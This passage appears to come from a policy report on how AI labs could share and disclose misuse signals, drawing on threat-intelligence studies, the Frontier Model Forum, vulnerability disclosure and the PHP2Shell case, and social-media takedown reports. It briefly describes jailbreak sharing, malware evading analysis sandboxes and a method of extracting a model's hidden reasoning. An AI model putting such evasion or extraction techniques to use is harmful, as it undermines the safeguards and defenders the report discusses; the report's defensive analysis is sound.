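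Recipients have limited time, however. Jhaveri and colleagues write in *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* that an average-sized internet provider can easily get thousands of abuse reports a day. A lab may get more done by sending each provider only the cases that provider can act on, rather than everything the lab finds.

### A free blocklist for the pandemic

Private notices only reach people the sender knows about. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition instead gave its blocklist to everyone. Joshua Saxe, a specialist at the security firm Sophos, founded the group in March 2020 to collect information on pandemic-related attacks, and it had more than 4,000 members within three months. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the group openly as researchers and tracked its list of malicious domains until July 2020.

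The coalition accepted 738 people into its group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten made 90 percent of the submissions. Commercial firms supplied most of the domains that reached the list.

Since anyone could join, the coalition had to check what members sent. It looked up each domain on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of 84 domain scanners. It added domains with ten or more detections to the list and left out those with fewer than four. Volunteers were supposed to review the cases in between, but they probably could not keep up. Only about 5 percent of the domains from the members' group made the list.

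The check prevented most false alarms. When the researchers visited 250 newly listed domains, they found only three legitimate sites. But few scanners recognise a new kind of attack, so the check also excluded much of what the coalition had set out to find. Of the 46,832 domains it listed, 2.6 percent contained a word related to the pandemic, fewer than contained "whatsapp". A list from the company DomainTools shows the opposite trade-off. In a sample of 250 entries, 6 percent were pandemic-related abuse, compared with 2 percent for the coalition, but 13 percent were legitimate sites, including a supplier of welding equipment in Wuhan.

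To measure the benefit, Bouwman and colleagues checked whether domain companies or existing filters, such as browser warnings, had acted against a domain before the coalition listed it. They had done so for 58.4 percent of all listed domains, but only 25.1 percent of those related to the pandemic. For the other three quarters of pandemic domains, the list gave defenders protection that these measures had not yet provided.

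The list mainly spread existing knowledge, since several VirusTotal scanners had already flagged nearly every domain on it. It was still useful to people who weren't customers of the companies behind those scanners. By May 2020, more than 60,000 network addresses were downloading the list. Some of the protection came too late, though, because 71 percent of the sites in the researchers' sample were unavailable within four hours of being listed.

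### Where indicators get stuck

A lab that gives an indicator to one security company might expect the others to have it soon. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues tested how well such sharing works. They wrote harmless programs that behaved like keystroke-recording software and submitted one to each of 30 security companies and services.

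Whenever someone ran one of these programs, it contacted a unique web address that encoded the original submission and some features of the computer. The program also left a modified copy of itself on the computer. If a second company later ran that copy, the researchers could tell from the new address that the first company had passed it on. They could also tell when somebody had received only the address, because that person looked it up without running the program.

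Companies analysed 20 of the 30 programs, usually within half an hour, but only 17 percent of the companies shared what they had extracted. Most of the information passed through four companies that served as hubs. One antivirus company seemed to wait about two days before passing files to a hub. Such delays meant that blocking or suspending a domain took up to 20 percent longer. A company may have a commercial reason to wait, because its customers pay for information that others don't yet have.

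Once the information spread, somebody usually acted on it. Services that filter web addresses often blocked the test domains within a day, and domain registrars suspended some of them after 8 to 11 days. The test programs were new and attacked nobody, so security companies might share information faster about a serious attack.

Attackers already exploit weaknesses in this system. Security companies run suspicious files on isolated computers called sandboxes, and some malware stops working when it recognises one. A public list on the software site GitHub gives the network addresses of known sandboxes, which helps malware recognise them. Galloway and colleagues searched VirusTotal for files containing the three sandbox addresses they had seen most often, and found 874 such files from a 90-day period. One antivirus company used a single address for just 8 percent of its analyses. In a simulation,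 malware that avoided this address prevented more than half of the later analyses that depended on the company's results.

The payroll lab should therefore send the password-stealing program to several companies, including a hub, and may also need to send updates. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked indicators for six serious software flaws across 16 providers, whose lists overlapped little. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first batch contained 44 percent of the 149 network addresses that providers eventually listed. Five days later, the share was 98 percent, but the last addresses took another 24 days. A single threat report published months after an investigation cannot provide this kind of coverage.

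### Labels that limit sharing

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. The current version has four main labels and a stricter form of one of them, amber.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the exchange | The name of an employee whose password the group stole |
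| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Those in the recipient's organisation who need it | The shared-card pattern, sent to another lab's fraud team |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | A domain under investigation, sent to a firm that protects universities |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of the fake login page, sent to university security teams |
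| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The domain, once the lab publishes it |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The labels are a convention and are legally binding only if a contract makes them so. A related scheme, the Permissible Actions Protocol, covers what a recipient may do with the information, which the labels leave open. Its red label allows only actions that the attacker cannot notice, such as searching stored records.

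### What AI labs share through the Frontier Model Forum

The best-known channel between AI labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its other members are Amazon and Meta. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

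The agreement covers three types of information. The first is vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it; members can share details of suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving detection systems, profiling threat actors and testing models. They could not use a competitor's information to make a more attractive product.

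The payroll case probably would not qualify, because the group misused a chatbot for ordinary fraud and the Forum designed the agreement for serious risks that existing channels handle poorly. Romance scams and fake news sites, which appear often in the labs' threat reports, may fall outside it for the same reason. Labs can still exchange signals about such cases directly.

The public knows little about what members have shared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May, it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but gave no examples or figures that would let outsiders judge them.

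The most specific known use of shared signals is to detect illicit distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose. Account signals should be especially useful because the same proxy services may buy access from several labs. But some methods leave a lab with fewer accounts to find. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties is harder to counter.

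### Shared databases of fingerprints

Companies can also share a way to recognise harmful content without sharing the content itself. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist material. When one member finds a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash. Other members compare uploads with the database and decide under their own rules what to do about a match.

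For images and videos, members can use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone crops or compresses a file. This makes them harder to evade than the file hashes at the bottom of the pyramid of pain. But someone who can test files against the database could keep editing a video until it no longer matches, which is a good reason to restrict access.

AI labs could share fingerprints of images that users upload or of malware that they ask a chatbot to repair. Fingerprints would be much less useful for prompts, because the payroll group can word a request for the same email in many ways. Errors can also spread through a shared database. If one member wrongly adds the fingerprint of a news report, others may remove the report too, and the journalist who wrote it cannot see why. Members can reduce this risk by reviewing matches themselves instead of removing them automatically.

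### Defenders outside the circle

Sharing groups often expect members to contribute in return for what they get. Bouwman and colleagues call the shared information a "club good", because people outside the group cannot use it. A small university has little to contribute and may not have anyone to attend the meetings. Small defenders like this may need the most help. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that AI could make small targets with weak defences, such as water utilities and local governments, more worthwhile to attack (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

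Small organisations can still benefit indirectly if their email provider or browser uses the shared information. Quad9, a free service that blocks malicious domains, apparently began using the coalition's list in May 2020, which protected people who had never heard of the coalition. Blocking does not help a university find out whether it was a past victim, unless a provider also searches its records. To help past victims, the lab can publish the domain after its partners have had time to act, when the payroll group has probably stopped using it anyway.

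Some AI companies, including SpaceXAI and every Chinese lab, are not members of the Forum either, although in February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies. The phishing group in OpenAI's October 2025 report was researching what it could automate with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek could read a public report but might not act on it, and nobody can ban a user who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

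### Leaks from members

Each additional recipient might leak a signal, often by accident. If an analyst visits a suspicious domain, the attacker who runs it can see the visit. Galloway and colleagues counted more than 100 lookups a day for some of their widely shared test domains. They also warn that uploading a file to a public scanning service can show attackers what defenders have detected and how fast they responded.

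A lab could use their test system to find leaks by giving each partner a different harmless domain labelled TLP:AMBER and watching for visits from anyone else. If a stranger visits one partner's domain, the lab knows which partner to ask first. This can deter careless sharing, but it cannot retrieve a secret. It also works better for domains than for account patterns, which nobody has to look up. The lab should therefore send the shared-card pattern only to fraud teams at companies that can search for it. Even then, the payroll group may become suspicious if three labs ban its accounts in the same week.

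### Antitrust law

Competitors who exchange information may worry about breaking antitrust law. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share, especially on distillation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. The lawyer Evan Miller sees less need for new law. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

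The most prominent antitrust disputes of autumn 2026 concern slowing AI development, not sharing threat signals. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September lawsuit, centred on subscribers' interests, alleging that the four companies had agreed to such a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption that would allow a joint slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also addresses slowing or coordinating releases. Unlike agreements of that kind, telling a competitor about payroll-check.example does not restrict what customers can buy.

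Sharing information about distillation carries more antitrust risk, because the accused companies compete with the labs sharing it. If several labs jointly decided to cut off a rival, a court might consider it a boycott. Labs can lower the risk by sharing only facts about accounts and traffic, not prices or product plans, and by letting each company decide for itself whom to ban. The Forum says it built its system to ensure antitrust compliance, but companies may still share less than they lawfully could while the guidance remains unclear.

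### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Private sharing can help defenders without giving the public any reason to believe a lab's account, as the dispute over GTG-1002 showed. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* also pointed out that the full text of the Forum's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

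The Forum could publish how many signals its members exchanged and how many bans followed, which would reveal nothing about any one detector. A partner could also state publicly that it had found the same actor in its own records, as OpenAI did with the operation Anthropic exposed. Such a statement is more convincing if the partner relied on separate evidence. If it only searched for the indicators another lab sent and trusted that lab's description of them, it would repeat any mistake the lab had made.

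## What does the practice of disclosing software vulnerabilities teach?

Private sharing protects a detection signal but leaves outsiders unable to check a lab's claims. People who look for software flaws have faced a similar choice since the 1980s. Most now tell the software's maker privately first, then tell everyone by a date fixed in advance. An AI lab can borrow parts of this practice, but the practice assumes that somebody can repair what publication exposes, and often nobody can repair an exposed detection signal.

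### From secrecy to a 90-day deadline

In the 1980s, a researcher who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software). Vendors often left these flaws unfixed for months or years because customers did not know about them and so could not complain. In 1993, frustrated specialists began posting flaws on Bugtraq, a public mailing list, sometimes with working attack code. This practice, called full disclosure, pushed vendors to act, but it also helped attackers exploit flaws before customers had a patch.

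Most of the industry has since adopted a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and withholds the details while the vendor prepares a fix. Many finders also set a deadline so that the vendor can't delay indefinitely. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws. Under its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019), the vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes them at the deadline.

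For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a macOS flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. If Apple releases a fix on 29 November, the details become public on 29 December. If it releases the fix on 27 January, they become public on 26 February. If it has no fix by 28 January, the details become public that day, and attackers can read them while the flaw is still open.

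Since July 2025, Project Zero has been testing a policy of announcing, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires. Willis (2025) announced the trial to shorten what the team calls the upstream patch gap. For example, a chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers build it into their updates, leaving phone owners exposed in the meantime. An early notice lets phone makers ask the chip maker about the fix.

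Willis said the notices would not help attackers because they contain no technical details, and called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change. A notice still suggests where to search. That was a small advantage when searching took skilled people weeks, but AI tools have since made searching much easier.

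### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

Publishing a flaw makes vendors repair it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) found that, at any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. If the chance had been 1 percent a day, it would rise to almost 2.5 percent, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40.

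Attackers also respond to disclosure. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When a vendor patched a previously unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. A patch shows attackers which code was wrong, and many users install it late.

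In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found a much larger rise in attacks after disclosure. They searched data from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before anyone disclosed it. They identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times. The increase is so large partly because the earlier attacks hit very few computers. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers already knew, so it is weak evidence about flaws that they might never have found.

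These results support giving the vendor time to fix a flaw before it is published, because attacks rise after publication. They don't support permanent secrecy, because vendors patch more slowly without publicity, and the victims in the 2012 study went 312 days without knowing what to look for.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its maintainers released patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a website's server. Many organisations needed the patches at once, and news of the flaws had spread before the patches were ready.

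| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw, but work on a fix stalls |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the same root cause |
| 17 October | Amazon sees an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The flaws' identifiers appear online, and officials warn of the coming patches |
| 21 October | Chainguard publishes fixed software early, and hours later PHP releases its patches |
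| 19 November | PHP repairs seven critical flaws, including an incomplete PHP2Shell fix |

The first delay arose within PHP's security team. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody in 2024 knew a working way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other developers' extensions. The team needed consensus but could not reach it, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" caused by the team's decision-making process and lack of resources. It now wants companies that run on PHP to help fund security, according to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026).

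Work became urgent once Calif reported a working attack. The PHP project publishes source code, which Linux distributors and others turn into the software that most servers run, so the team gave distributors the patch in advance. According to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), it also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare on rules to protect sites that would patch late. The release came 71 days after Calif's report, well within Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

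Three leaks disrupted the last two days. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes the first, a post on the forum Hacker News that gave the flaws' identifiers, their general type and the affected versions. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, advised organisations in *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) to prepare to patch and to consider isolating exposed applications until they could patch. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day and reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or attacks began.

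The other leaks revealed more. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which sped up other people's attempts to build one. The Foundation checked several of these attempts on the evening of 20 October and found that none worked. Then Chainguard, one of the distributors, published fixed software more than six hours before everyone else, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

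Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. Lorenc was still right to think attackers might already know about the vulnerability. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon had detected an attempt to exploit it four days before disclosure. But publishing early protected Chainguard's own users while putting everyone else's at risk.

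*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacker activity surged soon after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attacks in four countries compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. But the mass break-ins that many people feared had not happened by late October, when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Meanwhile, companies and governments had taken hundreds of websites offline. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

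Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, but that "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit. None of these accounts links a successful attack to the Hacker News post, which fits Willis's view that attackers gain little from learning that a flaw exists. This is weak support, though, because only about a day passed between the post and the patch, whereas a Project Zero notice can be public for almost 90 days without a patch.

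### Who makes the repair

A complete patch closes the flaw on a server, no matter what attackers know about it. Suppose administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers every two weeks. After eight weeks, about 6 percent are still vulnerable, and publishing the full details then endangers only those.

When a lab publishes a detection signal, the attackers fix the behavior that gave them away. Suppose the payroll lab's shared-card pattern catches 60 of every 100 fraud groups. If half of those 60 read about it and buy more cards, it catches 30. Customers can't install a patch to catch the other 30, so the lab has to find a new signal. Waiting eight weeks to publish would help only if the lab used the time to find one.

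Software patches are less final than this comparison suggests. Greig cites security company Cisco Talos's estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, largely because they run versions that PHP no longer maintains. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that the first fix was also incomplete. Disclosure can therefore keep causing harm for years. Still, every installed patch reduces that harm, whereas the harm from publishing a signal grows with every group that adapts.

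The argument that attackers will find out anyway is also stronger for software flaws than for a lab's account signals. Anyone can examine PHP's source code, and Calif and OpenAI reported the same problem on the same day. Attackers may have found it independently too. If others are likely to discover a flaw soon, a finder who stays silent mostly keeps the information from defenders. The payroll pattern, by contrast, comes from payment records that only the lab can see. Attackers can still learn it by probing, but they need accounts, cards and time.

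### Safeguard flaws and retired signals

Some things a lab might disclose are like software flaws. Moonshot's method of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning exploited a weakness in how Anthropic's interface handled coded references. Anthropic could restrict the interface and then describe the method, much as a vendor describes a flaw after patching it. A lab has an advantage over PHP's maintainers because its model runs on its own servers, so a fix reaches every customer at once, without waiting for distributors or administrators.

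Two conditions from software disclosure still apply. Other labs may have the same weakness, so they should hear about it before the public does, as the Linux distributors did. The lab also needs to test its fix against variations of the attack, because a description of a partly repaired safeguard shows attackers where to keep trying. The lab cannot force a repair on models that people have already downloaded, which resemble the old PHP versions that no longer receive patches.

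A lab can also publish a signal safely once it has a replacement. Suppose the payroll lab develops a second signal based on how the group's accounts request login pages. It runs both signals side by side for two months and finds that the new one catches nearly every group that the card pattern catches. The lab would then lose little detection ability if the card pattern stopped working. This works only if the signals are independent. If both depend on the 38 accounts belonging to one network, a group that breaks up its network after reading the report could defeat both.

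### Deadlines and delayed release

Deadlines would also help with withheld detection methods, because secrecy tends to continue by default. The PHP team left its flaw open for two years because it postponed a hard decision, and nobody outside knew enough to object. A 90-day deadline in 2024 would have forced the team to choose an imperfect fix. It could also have revealed the flaw to attackers before a fix existed, so a deadline needs an exception for cases where publication would clearly do more harm than secrecy.

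A delayed release separates what others need now from what can wait. The payroll lab could publish payroll-check.example immediately and set a date six months later for reviewing the card pattern. Until then, it could keep using the pattern to catch groups while looking for a replacement. On the review date, it would publish the pattern or record why the lab still needs it.

But the lab would be setting its own deadline and could quietly ignore it, whereas Project Zero sets deadlines for other companies, which cannot extend them on their own. The lab could borrow from Project Zero's 2025 trial and announce at the outset that it is withholding one account signal from the case and will review that decision on 1 June. Readers would then know that the report is incomplete and when to ask for the rest, while the banned group would learn almost nothing, since it already knows that something exposed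 it.

PHP's conditions for releasing early are also worth copying. A lab has little reason to wait if the signal has leaked or several groups have already started to evade it. Publication can then help other labs without much further harm to the first.

A delay may also protect less than it used to. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, told Barnes that people can now turn a patch into a working attack much faster than before. Project Zero's 30-day delay after a fix therefore protects users less if attackers can work out the details from the fix itself. Bans likewise give the payroll group clues to the card pattern, so a delay mainly keeps the pattern from groups that have not yet lost accounts.

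### Proving later what the lab knew

If the lab waits until June to explain that shared cards exposed the group in December, readers cannot tell whether it invented the explanation afterwards. A cryptographic commitment can rule out later changes to the text without revealing it early. It relies on a hash function, which computes a fingerprint of the text. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

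The payroll lab would proceed as follows:

1. It writes a statement, *m*: "We flagged 38 accounts because they paid with three cards and started work within the same twenty minutes."
2. It generates a long random number, *r*, and stores it secretly with the statement.
3. It joins the two and calculates their fingerprint, *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". With SHA-256, *c* can be written as 64 letters and digits.
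4. It prints *c* in its December report, so that many people have a dated copy.
5. In June it publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and if the result equals *c*, the lab had exactly this text in December.

The random number stops attackers from finding the rule by trial and error. Suppose the lab commits to its full detection rule without one, and attackers guess the wording but not the three numbers in it. With 19 plausible limits for accounts per card (2 to 20), 60 for minutes and 99 for the classifier score, there are 112,860 combinations. An ordinary computer could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched. If the lab put a 256-bit random number in front of the rule before hashing it, attackers would have to guess that number too, which is impossible in practice.

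Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it described software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Most had no patch yet, so Anthropic published hashes of documents about some of them and promised to replace each hash with the document once the disclosure process for that flaw was complete. Readers could not examine the flaws in April, but they could later check that Anthropic had written the documents before the vendors announced the flaws.

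A commitment proves that a text existed but doesn't prove that it was true. A software vendor can test a claimed flaw and usually confirms it by releasing a patch. But nobody outside the payroll lab can reproduce the card pattern from the statement alone, so an auditor would have to compare the statement with the lab's records.

A lab could also cheat by committing to several explanations and revealing only the one that later looks best. It can avoid suspicion of this by stating how many commitments belong to each case and when it will open or review each one. If it commits to each signal separately, with a new random number each time, it can reveal an old signal and keep a useful one secret for longer.

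### How the US government decides whether to tell

The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the interests that different parts of the government have in a flaw. Intelligence agencies look for unknown flaws because they can use them to break into foreign computers. If they tell the vendor, they protect everyone who uses the software but will probably lose that access. The White House published the current charter for the process in 2017.

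An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). The flaw then goes to a board whose members come from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to discover the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police and military work. They also consider the effects on American companies and relations with other countries.

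The board tries to reach consensus but can vote if it fails, which avoids the kind of deadlock that delayed PHP's fix. It can also choose a middle course, such as telling allied governments or publishing advice that reduces the danger without describing the flaw. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

The WannaCry attack showed how much harm a wrong decision about disclosure can do. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the agency's attack tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, WannaCry used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

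The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but an AI lab should not copy that preference for every signal. A flaw that the NSA keeps secret leaves hospitals open to attack by anyone else who finds it. Keeping a card pattern secret does not create that risk, although other labs may miss the same fraudsters. A lab's case for disclosure is more like the government's when the lab is withholding a weakness that its competitors share or a domain that is still being used to attack universities.

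The procedure is easier to transfer. Losing a signal directly affects a lab's investigators, while universities and other labs take no part in the discussion. The board's mixed membership is meant to correct a similar imbalance, and a lab could ask someone outside the detection team to argue for publication.

The government's version is weak on public accountability. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, but it did not report how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it chooses secrecy. A lab could publish how many signals it withheld and how many it later released, without describing any of them.

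## What happened when social media platforms published their takedowns?

Like AI labs, social media companies find misuse in account data that only they can see. Facebook (now Meta) and Twitter (now X) have been publishing their findings for longer than the labs have, mostly on covert influence operations, in which people use fake identities to sway public debate. The operators adapted constantly, but in the best-documented case they seem to have responded mainly to blocked accounts and links, and much less to what the companies published.

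### What Facebook and Twitter disclosed

Facebook's first report, in 2017, covered a Russian operation linked to the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary social media users. The company removes such networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for accounts working together under false identities to mislead people. It can therefore act against a network without judging whether the posts are true.

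A typical case study gives the number of accounts, their followers, their spending on adverts, some sample posts and, where possible, the organisation responsible. For example, Meta's *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) links a campaign against Qatar to LT Media, a firm based in Vietnam, and reports that the network spent about $1.2 million on adverts. In August 2022, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) included technical indicators, and from then on outsiders could also search for traces of an operation. A later list of indicators for a network in Bangladesh includes web domains and accounts on X, Telegram, YouTube and TikTok.

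Twitter released whole archives of tweets from accounts it had taken down, so researchers could study everything the accounts had posted instead of examples a company had picked. The first archive, released in October 2018, contained more than ten million tweets from accounts that Twitter had connected to the Internet Research Agency or to Iran. Twitter used codes in place of the names of accounts with few followers, in case it had wrongly included a real person. It added more archives until December 2021, when it announced that it would give future data to vetted researchers. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff.

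This material is mostly at level 2 (behaviour) and level 3 (indicators) on the scale of detail. Neither company routinely published the account data it used to connect the accounts. In May 2024, Meta wrote that "operational slip-ups" had exposed a network aimed at Moldova and Madagascar, but it did not describe them. In the same report, Meta declined to give "details that may tip off malicious groups" about its daily work against another operation, a reason that AI labs rarely state so openly.

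An archive can reveal something about how a company detects accounts, even if the company explains nothing. Another group could look for features that the caught accounts share, such as similar names or creation dates. It would have to guess which features led to their detection, because the archive doesn't include login records or the accounts that Twitter missed.

Meta still publishes threat reports, but less often. It published them quarterly for years, then released one in March 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and another in August. The August *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also covers fraud, terrorism, spyware and misuse of AI. Meta continues to post indicators on GitHub. X still removes fake accounts, but outsiders may have to learn about the removals from other sources. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI described a set of fake X accounts that X appeared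 to have already suspended on its own.

### How outsiders used the material

Most operations use several platforms, so an investigator who sees one part can help others find the rest. In February 2024, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported on suspicious X accounts posting about the Israel-Hamas war. Meta looked for similar activity and found 510 Facebook accounts, which it traced to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. DFRLab published further research on the network while Meta was still investigating.

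An AI lab can also provide the first lead. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a fake youth movement in Ghana that Meta found after OpenAI shared information about a small part of it. Meta then linked the movement to a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates.

People can use some published indicators without access to network logs. In 2019, the analysis firm Graphika described a Chinese operation and named it Spamouflage. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Threat Report*, traced it across more than 50 platforms and forums, starting from public reporting about attacks on a human-rights group. They published a selection of the operation's headlines, which anyone can paste into a search engine.

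Outsiders can also test a company's accusations. In December 2022, Meta attributed the Russian operation Doppelganger to two companies, Structura National Technology and the Social Design Agency. The EU sanctioned both companies in 2023, and the US Treasury did in 2024. The American and French governments added their own findings to Meta's.

But the indicators are easy to misuse. Meta warns that sharing an operation's links does not make someone part of it, because real people also share fake articles. Anyone who uses a published list to accuse an account needs further evidence.

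### The online operations kill chain

Companies and researchers had trouble comparing their findings because they used different terms for the same behaviour. Models for hacking also left out much of what fraudsters and propagandists do. Nimmo and Hutchins, then both at Meta, proposed a common model called the online operations kill chain in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023). It divides an operation into ten "links", each a broad type of activity. An operation may skip some links, and defenders who block one link can disrupt at least part of the operation.

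The table applies the model to PeaceData, a fake news site that the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020. Nimmo and Hutchins reconstructed the case from reports by Facebook, Twitter and Graphika and from press interviews with people the site had deceived.

| Link | What the PeaceData operators did |
|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Opened encrypted email and PayPal accounts and set up websites |
| Disguising assets | Gave fake editors computer-generated faces |
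| Gathering information | Searched social media for freelance writers |
| Coordinating and planning | Used encrypted email and WhatsApp |
| Testing platform defences | None listed |
| Evading detection | Recruited an unwitting American to run political adverts on Facebook |
| Indiscriminate engagement | No evidence |
| Targeted engagement | Posted links in Facebook groups with matching politics |
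| Compromising assets | No evidence |
| Enabling longevity | Denied the exposure in public and to their writers |

Investigators can use the model to look for the earliest point where they could catch an operation. In an example from Nimmo and Hutchins, a network registers accounts through an unusual email provider and gives them computer-generated profile pictures. A platform that looks for this combination might stop new accounts before they post. If other operations use the same kind of picture but different email providers, the platform should work on detecting the pictures first.

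Nimmo and Hutchins also distinguish between audiences. Within a company, investigators can record the exact combination of network address, email domain, malware and posting pattern. They might share network addresses with other companies and tell the public about distinctive behaviour, such as the pairs of URLs that one Chinese operation always posted together. Meta has since arranged its published indicators by link in the kill chain. Its entry on the Bangladeshi network includes the operators' shift pattern, with most posts between 13:00 and 18:00 GMT. Login times recorded by a lab would be a level 4 signal, but anyone could work out this shift pattern from the times on public posts.

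### Four years of Doppelganger

The Doppelganger operation began soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its operators copied the websites of well-known news outlets, filled the copies with anti-Ukraine articles and spread the links through fake accounts and adverts. Meta has published updates on the operation since September 2022, so readers can follow how its methods changed.

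| Period | What the operators did on Meta's platforms |
|---|---|
| June to mid-September 2022 | Linked directly to the copied news sites |
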